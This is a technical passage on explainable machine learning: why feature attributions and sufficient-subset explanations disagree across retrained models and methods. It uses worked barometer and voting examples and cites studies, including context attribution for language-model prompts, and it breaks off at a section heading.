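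In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) studied models that identify which object in a driving scene caused the car's action, such as a pedestrian who made it stop. They used 2,131 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of driving videos, with labels from DriveLM that mark the relevant objects. The scenes were described by features such as the distance between objects and how they moved. They trained 100 gradient-boosting models, which all performed within 2% of each other. They also trained 116 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together, and kept the 32 that reached at least 95% of the best one's performance.

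They ranked each model's features with SHAP, a widely used attribution method. They compared the full rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The average W was 0.32 for the boosting models and 0.07 for the graph networks, equivalent to average rank correlations between pairs of models of about 0.31 and 0.04. The boosting models' top features were more consistent than their full rankings. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.6 and 0.9 for which features ranked at the top.

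Among models that identified the right object, the average W was higher, at 0.40 for boosting and 0.14 for the graph networks. The increase for the graph networks may be partly an artefact, because random rankings from m models have an average W of 1/m. If only seven networks were right about a scene, W would average 0.14 by chance, and if only one was right, W would automatically be 1.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained networks from different starting weights until they gave the same outputs on the dataset. The networks' attributions still differed significantly, so different predictions on the data cannot fully explain such disagreement.

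Apicella and colleagues warn, however, that different attributions do not prove that two models work by different mechanisms. Some methods score an input by the slope of the output, or how fast the output changes as that input changes. For example, the outputs of the models x and x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between −9 and 11. Someone comparing the scores could conclude that the models treat x very differently, even though they are almost interchangeable. Many attribution methods also use random samples, so their scores can change even when the model stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) therefore measures the variation from retraining separately from the variation that SHAP produces on a fixed model.

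### Why no ranking can suit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Write φ_j(f) for the attribution score of feature j in model f. The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to f if j ranks above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model.
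- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

If two near-optimal models score a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to both models. Suppose model f scores feature j above feature k, and model g scores k above j. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it keeps this order for g, but a ranking faithful to g must put k above j. If the ranking instead puts k above j, the same contradiction arises with f.

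Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Their theorem is about comparisons between models, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what the scores for one model can establish. The proof doesn't involve correlation, accuracy or how the attribution method works. They define "faithful" as agreement with the scores, so a ranking can be faithful in this sense even if the scores misrepresent the model.

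Correlation between features helps to create models that rank them in opposite orders. Suppose that swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and that the class includes, for every model, a version with the two features' roles swapped. Any model that favours one feature then has an equally accurate counterpart that favours the other. Real features are rarely so symmetrical, so researchers have to check whether good models rank them differently. Zero correlation does not always prevent opposite rankings, although Caraker and colleagues list it as a way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Two independent features with equal effects could also swap ranks between models trained on limited data.

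### Bounds that need further assumptions

For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequal the scores of two equally useful features will be. This result requires assumptions that the theorem itself does not. One is that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, which means dividing cases according to that feature's value. Another gives the number of splits on each feature. If the model has T trees and the features have a correlation of ρ, the feature chosen first gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the other gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of

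1/(1 − ρ²).

The feature chosen first should therefore score about five times as high as the other when ρ is 0.9, but the ratio of splits measured in simulations was much smaller.

| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees up to six splits deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 2.03 |

A corrected formula, 1/(1 − αρ²) with α about 0.6, fits trees with one split fairly well, but Caraker and colleagues describe all these figures as order-of-magnitude predictions. Errors in the formula do not affect the theorem.

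### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 gradient-boosting models on each, changing only the seed, and ranked the features with SHAP. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the others.

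A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, so the survey does not show that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could qualify. But a test with 20 models can easily miss a pair whose order changes only slightly more often than the threshold, so the true share of datasets may be higher.

High correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, borrowers' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but the models always ranked them in the same order because age was about three times as important. The ranking is most likely to change when the features are both correlated and similarly important. Caraker and colleagues' simulations gave conflicting results on how similar they must be. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' effects,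 the order flipped 48% of the time in one set of simulations and never in another.

They trained 20 neural networks on a standard breast-cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 tumours. Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 380 (87%) were unstable, compared with 162 (37%) for gradient boosting. To check how much of this instability came from SHAP itself, they also applied SHAP 20 times to one fixed network, with a different random sample of comparison cases each time.

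| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs | Flip rate for "worst perimeter" and "worst area" |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP's sample of 50 cases | 47 (11%) | 0% |
| SHAP's sample of 200 cases | 18 (4%) | 0% |
| The network | 380 (87%) | 40% |

Random sampling by SHAP therefore accounts for only a small part of the instability. But the 87% may overstate the effect of retraining, because each seed also changed the split between training and test tumours. When Caraker and colleagues kept the split fixed for gradient boosting, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102.

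### Averaging over 25 models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness and allowing ties. Their method, DASH, trains about 25 models with different seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and then averages these values over the models. The noise in the result shrinks as the number of models grows, much as it does when researchers add patients to a gene study. If the true difference between two features' average scores is Δ and the difference varies between models with standard deviation σ, the number of models needed to keep the risk of reversing their order below 5% is about

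2.71 × σ²/Δ².

Averaging over 25 models works if Δ is at least a third of σ. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, it reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. By the formula, the most unstable pair in the breast-cancer data needed about 120 models, and its order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so if they sampled without replacement, every average used the same models and could not change.

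Averaging alone also cannot produce a tie. If two features are interchangeable, the difference between their averages shrinks as the number of models grows, but chance still determines which average is higher. A researcher therefore needs a rule for reporting ties. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting one when the difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

A ranking can be stable across seeds but unstable across samples of patients. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling in their gradient-boosting software, all 50 models trained on the same data gave identical rankings. But when they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the data, 45 pairs were unstable. Drawing conclusions about a population therefore requires varying the data as well as the seed.

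An average can also hide how the models differ. A feature might have a middling score either because every model uses it a little or because half the models use it heavily and the rest ignore it. Fisher and colleagues calculate the range of a feature's importance across the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is well above zero, every good model in the class relies on the feature. For each barometer the lowest value is zero, because an equally accurate model does not use it. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that importance measures for the Rashomon set can themselves be unstable, and proposes a method that also accounts for variation in the data.

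### Conclusions about the data and about one model

Suppose one storm program uses only the hall barometer and another uses only the kitchen barometer. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the hall reading in the first program and to the kitchen reading in the second. A method that gave both programs the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them. When models use different inputs, different attributions are not evidence of error.

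It would be a mistake to conclude from one program that only the hall barometer carries information about storms. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns against such conclusions for a similar reason. It compared the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and found that their feature rankings differed, so explaining a single model does not reliably show how the features relate to the outcome. A biologist who wants a shortlist of informative genes should therefore look at many models, and averaging over them can help.

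But an average cannot explain a particular model. Averaging the attributions of the two storm programs gives each barometer half the credit, which is wrong for both programs. Repairing the kitchen barometer would not help the owner of the program that uses the hall barometer. Spieker and colleagues propose asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, instead of why a model made it. This is a useful question about the task, but when something has gone wrong with a particular car, we still need to ask why its model made the prediction it did.

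The distinction matters for loan decisions. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, the main reason given to 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving applicants the averaged reasons because these are stable. But applicants need to know why the lender's model rejected them, even if retraining the model would have changed the reason. If the model relies on salary and ignores bonuses, while the averaged explanation includes both, an applicant who follows that explanation and negotiates a larger bonus will still be rejected.

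Caraker and colleagues also argue that checking a single model for discrimination with SHAP is like tossing a coin if a stand-in for a protected characteristic, such as a postcode, correlates with a similarly important feature. This is a good objection to a claim about every model the lender might train, but not to an audit of the model in use, because one model may rely on the postcode while another does not. If the lender retrains the model, the auditor should repeat the audit. Caraker and colleagues partly agree, since they say that their theorem describes the Rashomon set and not a single deployed model, and they recommend reporting a model's own scores, with a warning about instability, when someone needs to debug it.

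If scores change while the model stays fixed, at least some of them must be inaccurate. But stable scores can still be inaccurate. A method that always ranked features alphabetically would be stable but provide no information about the model.

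## Several sufficient subsets for one prediction

Retraining can change which inputs a model uses, but even when the model and the input are fixed, several minimal subsets of the input may each be sufficient for the same prediction. A method that reports only one of them omits others that support the prediction just as well.

Majority voting is a simple example. A program receives five inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least three of them are 1. Suppose all five are 1. Fixing any three guarantees the output whatever the other two are. Fixing only two does not, because the other three could all be 0. Every set of three inputs is therefore a minimal sufficient subset, and there are

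5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

such sets. They all have the same size, so asking for the smallest one does not settle the matter. With 21 inputs, where a majority is 11, there are 352,716. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, use a similar voting rule to prove that the number of minimal subsets can grow in proportion to 2^n/√n, where n is the number of inputs.

The number of sufficient subsets can be much larger in practice. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) studied decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of yes-or-no tests and which many people consider easy to interpret. For one image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the tree's decision had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient subsets. The two that Audemard and colleagues display differ in many pixels.

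The five storm models also have different sufficient subsets. A subset is sufficient here if fixing its values keeps the output exactly the same, whatever value the other reading takes.

| Model | Minimal sufficient subsets at (1,1) | Minimal sufficient subsets at (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | {x1} | {x1} |
| x2 | {x2} | {x2} |
| average | {x1, x2} | {x1, x2} |
| max(x1, x2) | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} |
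| min(x1, x2) | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |

With the max model, one low reading is enough to predict a storm, but ruling one out takes both readings. The same model can therefore have one subset for one input and two for another. If someone reports only {x1} at (1,1), the model could be either x1 or max.

### The sufficient input subsets algorithm

Carter and colleagues designed an algorithm that can find several subsets for one prediction, using the threshold and mask from their definition.

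1. Start with every feature at its original value.
2. Try masking each remaining feature in turn, and keep the mask on the one whose loss lowers the output least. Repeat until every feature has a mask, and record the order.
3. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features form the first subset.
4. Mask that subset permanently and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the other features. Stop when these can no longer reach the threshold together.

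Step 2 continues even after the output falls below the threshold, because masking further features can raise it again. With 1,000 features, finding one subset takes about 500,000 runs of the model. In one long beer review, the algorithm found three separate groups of words, each enough alone for a neural network to predict a high aroma rating.

Removing any single feature from a subset that the algorithm returns drops the output below the threshold. Otherwise, step 3 would have reached the threshold one feature earlier. But removing two or more features together might still leave the output above the threshold, so the subset is not always strictly minimal.

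A more serious limitation is that the subsets cannot share features. In the vote with five ones, with a mask of 0, the algorithm finds three inputs and stops, because the other two are not a majority. It finds one of the 10 subsets, or one of 352,716 when there are 21 inputs. Carter and colleagues call the collection complete only in the sense that the leftover features do not reach the threshold. They chose non-overlapping subsets to keep the search manageable and the list short.

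Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gives the example of a model that rates the taste of a beer from the review "Tastes good, refreshing." Either "Tastes" with "good" or "Tastes" with "refreshing" is enough for its rating. The algorithm finds only one of these pairs because it cannot use "Tastes" in both.

The algorithm works better when the subsets do not overlap. Suppose a model computes a score from each of several separate groups of features, and every feature in a group is needed for that group's score to reach the threshold. Carter and colleagues prove that if the model outputs the largest score, the algorithm returns every group whose score reaches the threshold. If the model outputs the smallest score, and all the scores reach the threshold, the algorithm returns one subset that combines all the groups. At (1,1), it therefore finds {x1} and {x2} for the max model,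 and {x1, x2} for the min model.

### How masking can create subsets

The choice of mask can change the answer completely. Suppose the voting program adds up its five inputs and checks whether the total exceeds 2.5, and each input averages 0.5 in the data. If the mask is this average, a single unmasked vote gives

1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3,

which passes. The algorithm then returns five subsets of one input each, although no single vote can guarantee a majority. The cause is the mask, since nobody can cast half a vote. In their own networks, Carter and colleagues found that masking with averages changed predictions about as much as masking with values drawn at random from the data, while masking with zeros had a larger effect.

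Masking can also change how a model treats the remaining features, so a subset can be sufficient even if the model did not rely on it in the full input. Camburu describes a model that links each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer. In the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing," it rates the taste by the first "amazing" alone. If we mask the first "amazing" and "smell", the model links the second "amazing" to "Tastes". Those two words then form a sufficient subset, although the model does not use the second "amazing" to rate the taste in the full review.

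### Image classifiers that need 5% of the pixels

The same question arises for a well-known result about image classifiers. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied the algorithm to three types of neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes. On average, the subsets needed for 99% confidence contained only 2.2% to 2.5% of an image's pixels.

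For a larger test, they kept the 5% of pixels that the algorithm masked last, about 51 out of 1,024, and set the rest to zero. They tested the original networks on these images and trained new networks on them. For comparison, they also trained networks on a random 5% of pixels.

| Type of network | Trained and tested on full images | Trained on full images, tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
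|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

People could not reliably classify images from these subsets of pixels. Four volunteers classified 100 images that the networks had recognised with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%, while people who see full images are right about 94% of the time. Carter and colleagues say that a network "overinterprets" an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

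They considered whether the networks might simply be overconfident on strange images. Their main argument against this is that the new networks, trained on sparse images, classified sparse test images almost as well as networks that use full images. They concluded that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns.

But the selection may reveal the answer. The algorithm used the whole image to choose the pixels that best supported the original network's prediction, so their positions can carry information about that prediction. The results for mixed pairs of networks fit this explanation. ResNet20 networks scored 92.5% with full images but 94.9% when trained and tested on pixels that a ResNet18 had selected. Deleting 95% of an image adds no information about the object, so the improvement probably came from the ResNet18's choice of pixels.

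Random selection avoids this problem because it cannot reveal the class. The networks trained on a random 5% of pixels were right about half the time, against 10% for guessing, so even very sparse images contain information about the class. Accuracy with random pixels was higher still on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes. The network Inception v3 was 77.2% accurate with full images, 71.4% when trained on a selected 10% of pixels and 64.5% when trained on a random 10%. However, part of the near-perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be an artefact of how the algorithm chose the pixels.

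The subsets were also specific to one network. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18, trained separately on the same full images, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues suggest that many different patterns in the data can support accurate classification. Another possible reason is that the search picks pixels that suit how one network responds to masked images.

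Even for a fixed network, the location of a sufficient subset can depend on the search method. The original algorithm would need about 4 billion runs to find one subset in an ImageNet photograph, so Carter and colleagues developed a faster version that uses the slope of the output to mask 100 pixels at a time. Its subsets were concentrated near the borders of the photographs, which they took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the faster version also tended to select border pixels on CIFAR-10, where the original algorithm had given a different pattern. Carter and colleagues explain that the two versions found different, equally valid subsets, so the border pixels are enough for the network's decision, but other pixels may be too.

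### Explanations that a verifier can prove

Masking tests only one replacement for the missing features. A formal sufficient explanation must keep the decision the same for every replacement within a region. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines this region as all inputs x′ within distance ε of the original input x. A set S is sufficient if the network predicts the same class for every such x′ when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take theirs from x′.

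A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove such a claim or find a counterexample. To find a minimal set, researchers usually combine it with deletion:

1. Start with all the features in S.
2. Take the next feature in a chosen order and ask the verifier whether S would still be sufficient without it.
3. Remove the feature if the answer is yes, and keep it otherwise.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

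One pass is enough because if removing a feature breaks the guarantee early on, removing it later would too, when S is smaller and more of the other features can vary.

The order determines which minimal set the procedure returns. In the vote with five ones, the last three inputs in the order always remain. In the earlier example where the output is 1 if x1 is 1 or if x2 and x3 are both 1, starting with x1 leaves {x2, x3}, while starting with x2 leaves {x1}. To get a small set, we would want to try removing the least important features first. But Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that this requires knowing which features are important, which the explanation is supposed to show.

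Testing each feature separately and removing all those that pass would not work either, because features that can safely vary one at a time may change the decision when they vary together, as in the max model. FAME avoids choosing an order by calculating an upper limit on how far a whole group of features could move the output. If a shift that large would not change the decision, FAME removes the entire group at once.

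Finding the smallest set is much harder than finding a minimal one. Deletion finds a minimal set with one verifier query per feature, which is a manageable number even though each query can be slow. Finding the smallest set may require exponentially many queries because there are so many candidates. Bassan, Amir and Katz note that, for neural networks, this problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder than NP. Even for decision trees, where checking a single set is fast, no known method finds the smallest set quickly in every case.

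Some simpler networks are exceptions. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. Its method estimates how far changing each feature could push the total towards a different decision, sorts the features by this amount, and uses a binary search to find how many of the most influential ones it must fix. After the sorting, the number of queries grows logarithmically with the number of features. The result is a smallest sufficient set, though not always the only one. Majority voting, for example, is also additive and has 10 smallest sufficient sets.

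For ordinary image networks, the proven sets are still large. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up deletion by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output, so a set proven sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails because the range is too wide, the method tries again with a larger network. The average number of pixels left at the time limit was as follows:

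| Images | Time limit | Standard deletion | Deletion with merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 100 seconds | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 1,000 seconds | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 10,000 seconds | 502 | 231 |

Some of these sets would probably shrink further with more computing time. In 2026, FAME produced smaller sets in less time than VERIX+, a leading earlier method, and extended this kind of guarantee to a ResNet on CIFAR-10. But its bounds on the output are conservative, so it may keep some features that an exact verifier would remove.

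Bassan and colleagues also checked subsets from the masking algorithm of Carter and colleagues. Only 22% of them passed verification on MNIST, 6% on traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10. The subsets that failed can still be sufficient by their own definition. Masking makes one change to the other pixels, often a large one, while the verifier checks every change within a small distance, so a subset can pass either test and fail the other.

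### Subsets that are sufficient for every input

So far, each subset has been sufficient for one prediction. A set of features can also be sufficient for every input, so that their values always determine the model's output. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that only one minimal set of this kind exists if the features can vary freely.

To see why, suppose S and T are both sufficient for every input, and let x and y be any two inputs that agree on the features S and T share. A third input, z, can then copy x on the features in S and y on the features in T. The model gives x and z the same output because they agree on S, and it gives z and y the same output because they agree on T. So x and y have the same output, which means the shared features are sufficient by themselves. If S and T are both minimal, neither can contain any other features, so they are the same set.

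Deleting features in any order therefore leads to this set. It contains exactly the features that can change the output for some input when changed alone, which are the features the model uses if the test allows every combination of values. For the vote with five inputs, the set contains all five, even though any three are enough when all the votes are 1. The set is unique, but it may be too long to serve as an explanation. For a network that uses each pixel in at least some images, the set would contain every pixel.

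The minimal sufficient set may not be unique when features are correlated. If the two barometers always agree, only (0,0) and (1,1) can occur. Either {x1} or {x2} alone then determines the output of all five storm models, so each model has two minimal sets, even the one that outputs x1 and ignores x2. The proof fails because, for x = (0,0) and y = (1,1), the third input would have to be (0,1), which never occurs. The intersection property fails for the barometers for the same reason.

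Considering only possible inputs can also add sufficient subsets for a single prediction. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, describe a model that outputs its last feature. Suppose there are 21 features and the last is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are 1. If all 21 are 1, any ten of the first 20 guarantee the output. This gives 184,756 minimal sufficient subsets containing only features that the model ignores. The only other minimal sufficient subset contains just the last feature.

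Cooper and Amgoud propose discarding a subset if another one explains the same decision in all the same cases and more. In their example, this leaves only the last feature, because it explains every case in which the output is 1, while any particular ten features explain only some of them. But the rule doesn't eliminate either of two barometers that always give the same reading, since {x1} and {x2} explain exactly the same cases.

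### What one reported subset leaves open

From a single subset, a user can learn that the decision would stand if the other features changed in the way the method tested, but not how to change the decision. If a user sees only three of the five votes, reversing one of them still leaves four votes in favour. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant who is given one set of sufficient reasons could fix a problem on that list and still be rejected because of another set.

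A model may use a feature even if a sufficient subset omits it. For example, an auditor might receive a subset without the applicant's postcode, while another sufficient subset for the same decision includes it.

Audemard and colleagues suggest reporting which features appear in every minimal subset and which appear in at least one. In their example, a decision tree identifies a type of orchid from four properties, and the plant has all four. Fragrant flowers and a growth pattern called sympodial are enough for the identification, and so are large flowers, one or two leaves and sympodial growth. Sympodial growth is the only property in both subsets. In the vote with five ones, no input appears in every minimal subset, but each appears in six of the ten.

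A feature appears in every minimal sufficient subset exactly when changing it alone can change the decision, because then no subset without it is sufficient. Otherwise, all the other features together are sufficient, so some minimal subset leaves it out. For a neural network with yes-or-no inputs, we can check this by switching the feature once. Finding out whether a feature appears in at least one minimal subset is about as hard as finding the smallest sufficient subset. For decision trees, we can quickly list both the features that appear in every minimal subset and those that appear in at least one.

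## What attribution scores compute when inputs are redundant

A minimal sufficient subset lists some of the inputs that support a prediction, whereas an attribution method gives every input a score. When inputs are redundant, different methods can give very different scores for the same prediction, even if each calculates its scores correctly, because they measure different things. The disagreement would therefore remain even if retraining never changed the model.

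### Four attribution formulas

Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x with n features. The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to one feature:

∂f(x)/∂x_j.

If the gradient is 3, raising x_j by 0.01 while the other features stay the same raises the output by about 0.03. The gradient does not measure the effect of larger changes.

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline b, such as an all-black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes on the way:

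(x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂x_j at the point b + α(x − b)] dα.

Here α rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The score is the part of the total change in output that comes from the movement of x_j along this line. Bilodeau and colleagues also allow a set of baselines and average the score over the set.

Leave-one-out replaces a single feature with its baseline value, or deletes it, and records the difference:

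f(x) − f(x with x_j replaced by b_j).

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. We can get the same number by revealing the features one at a time in a random order, recording how much the expected output changes when feature j appears, and averaging over all orders. With two features there are only two orders, so

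φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

To calculate v(S), we fill in the features that are not in S. The interventional form takes their values from cases in the data, whether or not those cases match the features in S. The conditional form uses only the cases that match. These forms give, respectively, the correlation-breaking and correlation-preserving scores that Chen, Janizek and colleagues compared on loan and leukaemia data.

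### Scoring the five storm models

In the barometer example, half the cases are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The table gives the scores of the hall and kitchen readings at (1,1), where both readings are low and every model predicts a storm. Leave-one-out replaces a reading with 0, and the Shapley values use the data as the baseline.

| Model | Leave-one-out | Interventional Shapley | Conditional Shapley |
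|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) |
| x2 | (0, 1) | (0, ½) | (¼, ¼) |
| average | (½, ½) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |
| max(x1, x2) | (0, 0) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |
| min(x1, x2) | (1, 1) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |

The x1 model's expected output is ½ when neither reading is known. In the interventional form, revealing the hall reading (x1) raises this to 1 and revealing the kitchen reading (x2) changes nothing, so the scores are ½ and 0. In the conditional form, learning that the kitchen reading is low leaves only the cases in which the hall reading is also low. Whichever reading comes first therefore raises the expected output to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each reading comes first in half the orders, so each gets ½ × ½ = ¼, even though the model doesn't use the kitchen reading.

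Conditional Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs for cases that can occur. Two models that agree on all such cases get the same scores, so neither these scores nor accuracy can distinguish the five models.

Interventional values do separate x1 from x2, because they also use the model's outputs at (0,1) and (1,0). But they give the average, max and min models the same scores. The increase in expected output from ½ to 1 comes entirely from the first reading added with max, and entirely from the second with min. Averaging over the two orders removes this difference. The scores also match at (0,0), the other observed case, where each reading gets −¼ in all three models.

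Max, the average and min would get different scores if the program filled in the two missing readings independently of each other, because the baseline would then include (0,1) and (1,0). Each reading would score ⅛ for max, ¼ for the average and ⅜ for min. A Shapley value therefore means little unless the analyst reports how the program fills in missing features.

The two gradient methods also need the models to be defined between 0 and 1. The gradient is (1, 0) for x1 and (½, ½) for the average. It is undefined for max and min at (1,1), because both have a kink wherever the readings are equal. We can instead use smooth versions that agree with them at all four corners, x1 + x2 − x1·x2 for max and x1·x2 for min. Their gradients at (1,1) are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the same as their leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients from (0,0) gives (½, ½) for both smooth versions and for the average,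 so, like the Shapley values, it does not distinguish these three models.

Leave-one-out shows what would happen if one barometer failed and the other kept working. A score of zero does not show that the model ignores the barometer, as the max model demonstrates. A non-zero interventional Shapley value shows that the model responds to the input for some combination of values, though possibly one that never occurs. A value of zero does not show that the model ignores the input. For example, if a model outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, both Shapley values are zero at (1,1) relative to a baseline of (0,0), although changing either input alone would change the output. Conditional Shapley values measure how much information each feature provides about the model's output, whether or not the model uses that feature.

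### Required together or enough alone

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple model that rates film reviews. The model checks for "very good", "nice" and "good" in that order and returns 0.9, 0.7 or 0.6 for the first one it finds, or 0 if it finds none. One review calls a film both good and nice, so the rating is 0.7. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", even though "nice" alone is enough to produce the rating. A reader cannot tell from these scores whether the model needs both words or whether one is enough.

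A second review calls the film nice and very good. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", although the model gave its rating of 0.9 because of "very good". "Nice" scores highly because it would have mattered if "good" had been missing. The only minimal sufficient subset contains "very" and "good" and omits "nice". Camburu and colleagues regard both kinds of explanation as correct and suggest that reporting them together can explain the prediction more fully.

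Two additive methods can disagree even about a simple function. For min(x1, x2) at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Someone looking for the bottleneck would prefer the integrated gradients result, while someone dividing a payment between two partners would probably prefer the Shapley values.

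### When a prompt repeats a fact

Language models often receive redundant inputs. For example, a user might supply ten documents, three of which give the same figure. Context attribution methods score the passages in such a prompt, usually by their effect on the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer.

A model that answers correctly whenever at least one of m copies of a fact is present behaves like the max model. If m is 2 or more, each copy has a leave-one-out score of zero, because another copy remains when it is removed. If absent passages are deleted, each copy's Shapley value is 1/m of the fact's total effect, because only the first copy added makes a difference. Repeating a fact therefore pushes its copies down the ranking. For example, if an essential fact has an effect of 1 and appears four times, each copy scores 0.25 and ranks below an unrepeated passage with an effect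 of 0.4.

*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with ten sentences. The question is who issued the latest standard dose of a painkiller and what that dose is.

| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| The old manual gives a dose of 5 mg | −1 | −0.8 |
| The dose has changed to 8 mg | 0 | 0.7 |
| The 8 mg dose is in force | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gu Ning issued the update | 0 | 0.5 |
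| Gu Ning issued the 8 mg dose | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| The old 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Four irrelevant sentences | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

Leave-one-out gives the four sentences that contain the answer about the same scores as notices about hallway lights and lost access cards. A program that used these scores to shorten the prompt could delete the answer. However, the scores come from a small network trained to recognise relevant sentences, not from the language model that would answer the question. On two ordinary question sets, Chen and colleagues found that Shapley values and leave-one-out ranked relevant sentences above irrelevant ones almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.784 and 0.779 respectively on one set and 0.773 for both on the other. Leave-one-out was also faster, and its weakness matters mainly when the prompt contains duplicates.

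A surrogate method deletes random groups of passages many times and fits a simple model to the results:

log-probability of the answer ≈ w_0 + w_1·k_1 + … + w_n·k_n,

where k_i is 1 if the prompt kept passage i and 0 if not. The weights are the scores. ContextCite, a widely used method, works this way and favours solutions in which most weights are zero. For two copies of a fact, with an effect of 1 and an even chance of keeping each passage, an ordinary least-squares fit gives each copy a weight of ½. A copy makes a difference only when the other is absent, which happens half the time. But two passages that are useful only together also get ½ each, so the weights cannot distinguish copies from passages that need each other. With m copies the weight is (½)^(m−1), so it falls even faster than the Shapley value.

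Leave-one-out can take a lot of compute because it needs one model run per passage. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that far fewer runs can be enough to estimate all the scores. The number depends on the required accuracy and not on the prompt's length, provided that the output is "stable", meaning roughly that the effects of removing passages do not interact too strongly. In a small test with 12 passages, the one containing the answer had by far the largest effect, but the other 11 were about unrelated subjects, so the test did not involve redundancy. More accurate estimates would not solve the problem of duplicates, because their exact leave-one-out scores are zero.

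### Why exact duplicates can both score zero

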